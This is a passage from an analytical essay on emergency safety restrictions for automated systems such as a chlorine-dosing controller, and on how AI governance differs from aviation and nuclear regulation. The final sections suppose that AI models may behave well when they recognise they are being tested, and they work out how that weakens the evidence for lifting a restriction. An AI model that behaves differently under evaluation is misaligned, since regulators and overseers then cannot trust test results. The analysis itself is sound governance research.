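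*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) offers a way to keep the test for ending a restriction fair. A public authority first fixes the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions, and a separate statistical test then checks whether the system meets that standard. Anyone who repeats the test uses the same figures, so neither officials nor the developer can change the standard after seeing the results.

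The test conditions must include the dangerous ones. Lanotte shows that a high overall success rate can hide repeated failures in the cases that matter most. If 5% of days are hot, a system that fails on a fifth of them still succeeds on 99% of all days. A study that needs 30 hot days would take about 600 days of normal operation, so heating water in a test rig would be quicker.

If the study finds no harm, officials delete R, and S applies again as before. The verifier still has to check any controller that engineers changed in the meantime, and the lower limit in S still needs to be corrected through the ordinary procedure.

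### Abusing a power that can only tighten

Lowering a cap to zero passes the test of permitting nothing new, but it makes the plant's specification impossible to satisfy. Anyone who can tighten limits without restriction can therefore also switch a system off.

A company could use this power against a rival. For example, if its chlorine controller keeps the dose within 0.1 mg/L of the target and a rival's keeps it within 0.3 mg/L, a rule requiring 0.2 mg/L would exclude the rival's product, even if the difference has no effect on health. The company could present the rule as a precaution, and if reviewers lifted it after 14 days, the rival might already have lost its customers. Australia's treatment of Canadian salmon suggests checking whether officials have restricted every product that poses the same hazard.

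An attacker could do more damage than a competitor. Malomgré and Simoens rely on digital signatures to show that an update is genuine, but an attacker who stole the signing key could send every plant a cap of zero. Requiring two organisations to sign would make this harder and would delay a real emergency update only slightly, provided both always have staff on duty.

Limiting the fast track to prepared restrictions would prevent many of these abuses, because engineers would already have rejected any that leave no workable behaviour. For a newly written restriction, reviewers could use a tool like the one described in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), which searches for a short series of outside events that forces a violation whatever the system does. For the original cap of 2, with the lower limit corrected to m(T), the explanation would be a rise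 in temperature that takes the required dose above 2. Reviewers would still have to judge whether an impossible rule was written carelessly or dishonestly.

A company that reports a hazard in a rival's product may well be right, so regulators should accept the report. But the company should have no part in the decision, and it should have to disclose its interest.

### Where AI differs from the other cases

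*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and develops less predictably. Hatz replies that comparing two different fields can still help, because it is useful to learn why a policy that succeeded in one would not work in the other. Several differences matter for emergency amendments.

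A software update can reach every connected system within hours, whereas mechanics had to work on A320s one at a time. A faulty restriction would spread just as quickly, which is the main argument for releasing it in stages. Suppose that a restriction would cause trouble at 1 plant in 50 on its first day. If officials try it at 100 plants first, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87%.

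The other plants go without protection for an extra day. That delay adds little risk when the hazard is a by-product that may cause cancer over many years, but it could be far too long during a cyberattack.

An amendment also affects only the systems that someone still controls. The FAA can contact the registered owner of each aircraft, but a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies or force people to run them behind a shield. In the earlier example, an interim rule had to remove at least 60% of the harm to be worthwhile. If more than 40% of the harm comes from copies the developer cannot control, restricting the remaining systems cannot remove enough harm to justify the rule.

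The specification may be out of date for reasons that have no close equivalent in aviation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The chlorine controller could therefore change overnight without any action by the plant's operators. Its proof would then apply only to the old version, so the plant should switch to its backup until the verifier has checked the update.

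Hazards are also harder to express in numbers when an AI system gives advice or writes software. A chlorine cap limits something a sensor can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, with disputed borderline cases, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a system optimises for it. Officials could still restrict something precise, such as internet access, but this might block a lot of harmless activity.

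Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, much as Boeing and Merck did about their products. Outsiders could often get evidence about those products elsewhere, because hospitals record heart attacks and investigators can examine a wreck. But records of what an AI agent did may exist only on its developer's computers. The test that Levy and Perl propose would help a little, since it requires running the model but not access to its internal workings. However, it measures ordinary errors and does not cover deliberate attacks.

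Models may also behave differently when somebody tests them, which chlorine does not. This makes it harder to justify ending a restriction. In the earlier example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real hazard found none, and the probability of the hazard fell from 10% to 2.3%. If half of the dangerous models that would otherwise fail such a trial behave well because they recognise it as a test, the chance of detection drops to 40%. The same reassuring result then leaves a probability of

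(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.066, or 6.6%.

That is above the break-even point of 6%, so the restriction should stay. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one test would probably recognise the next. Reviewers would learn more from records of how the model behaves in ordinary use while the restriction is in force.
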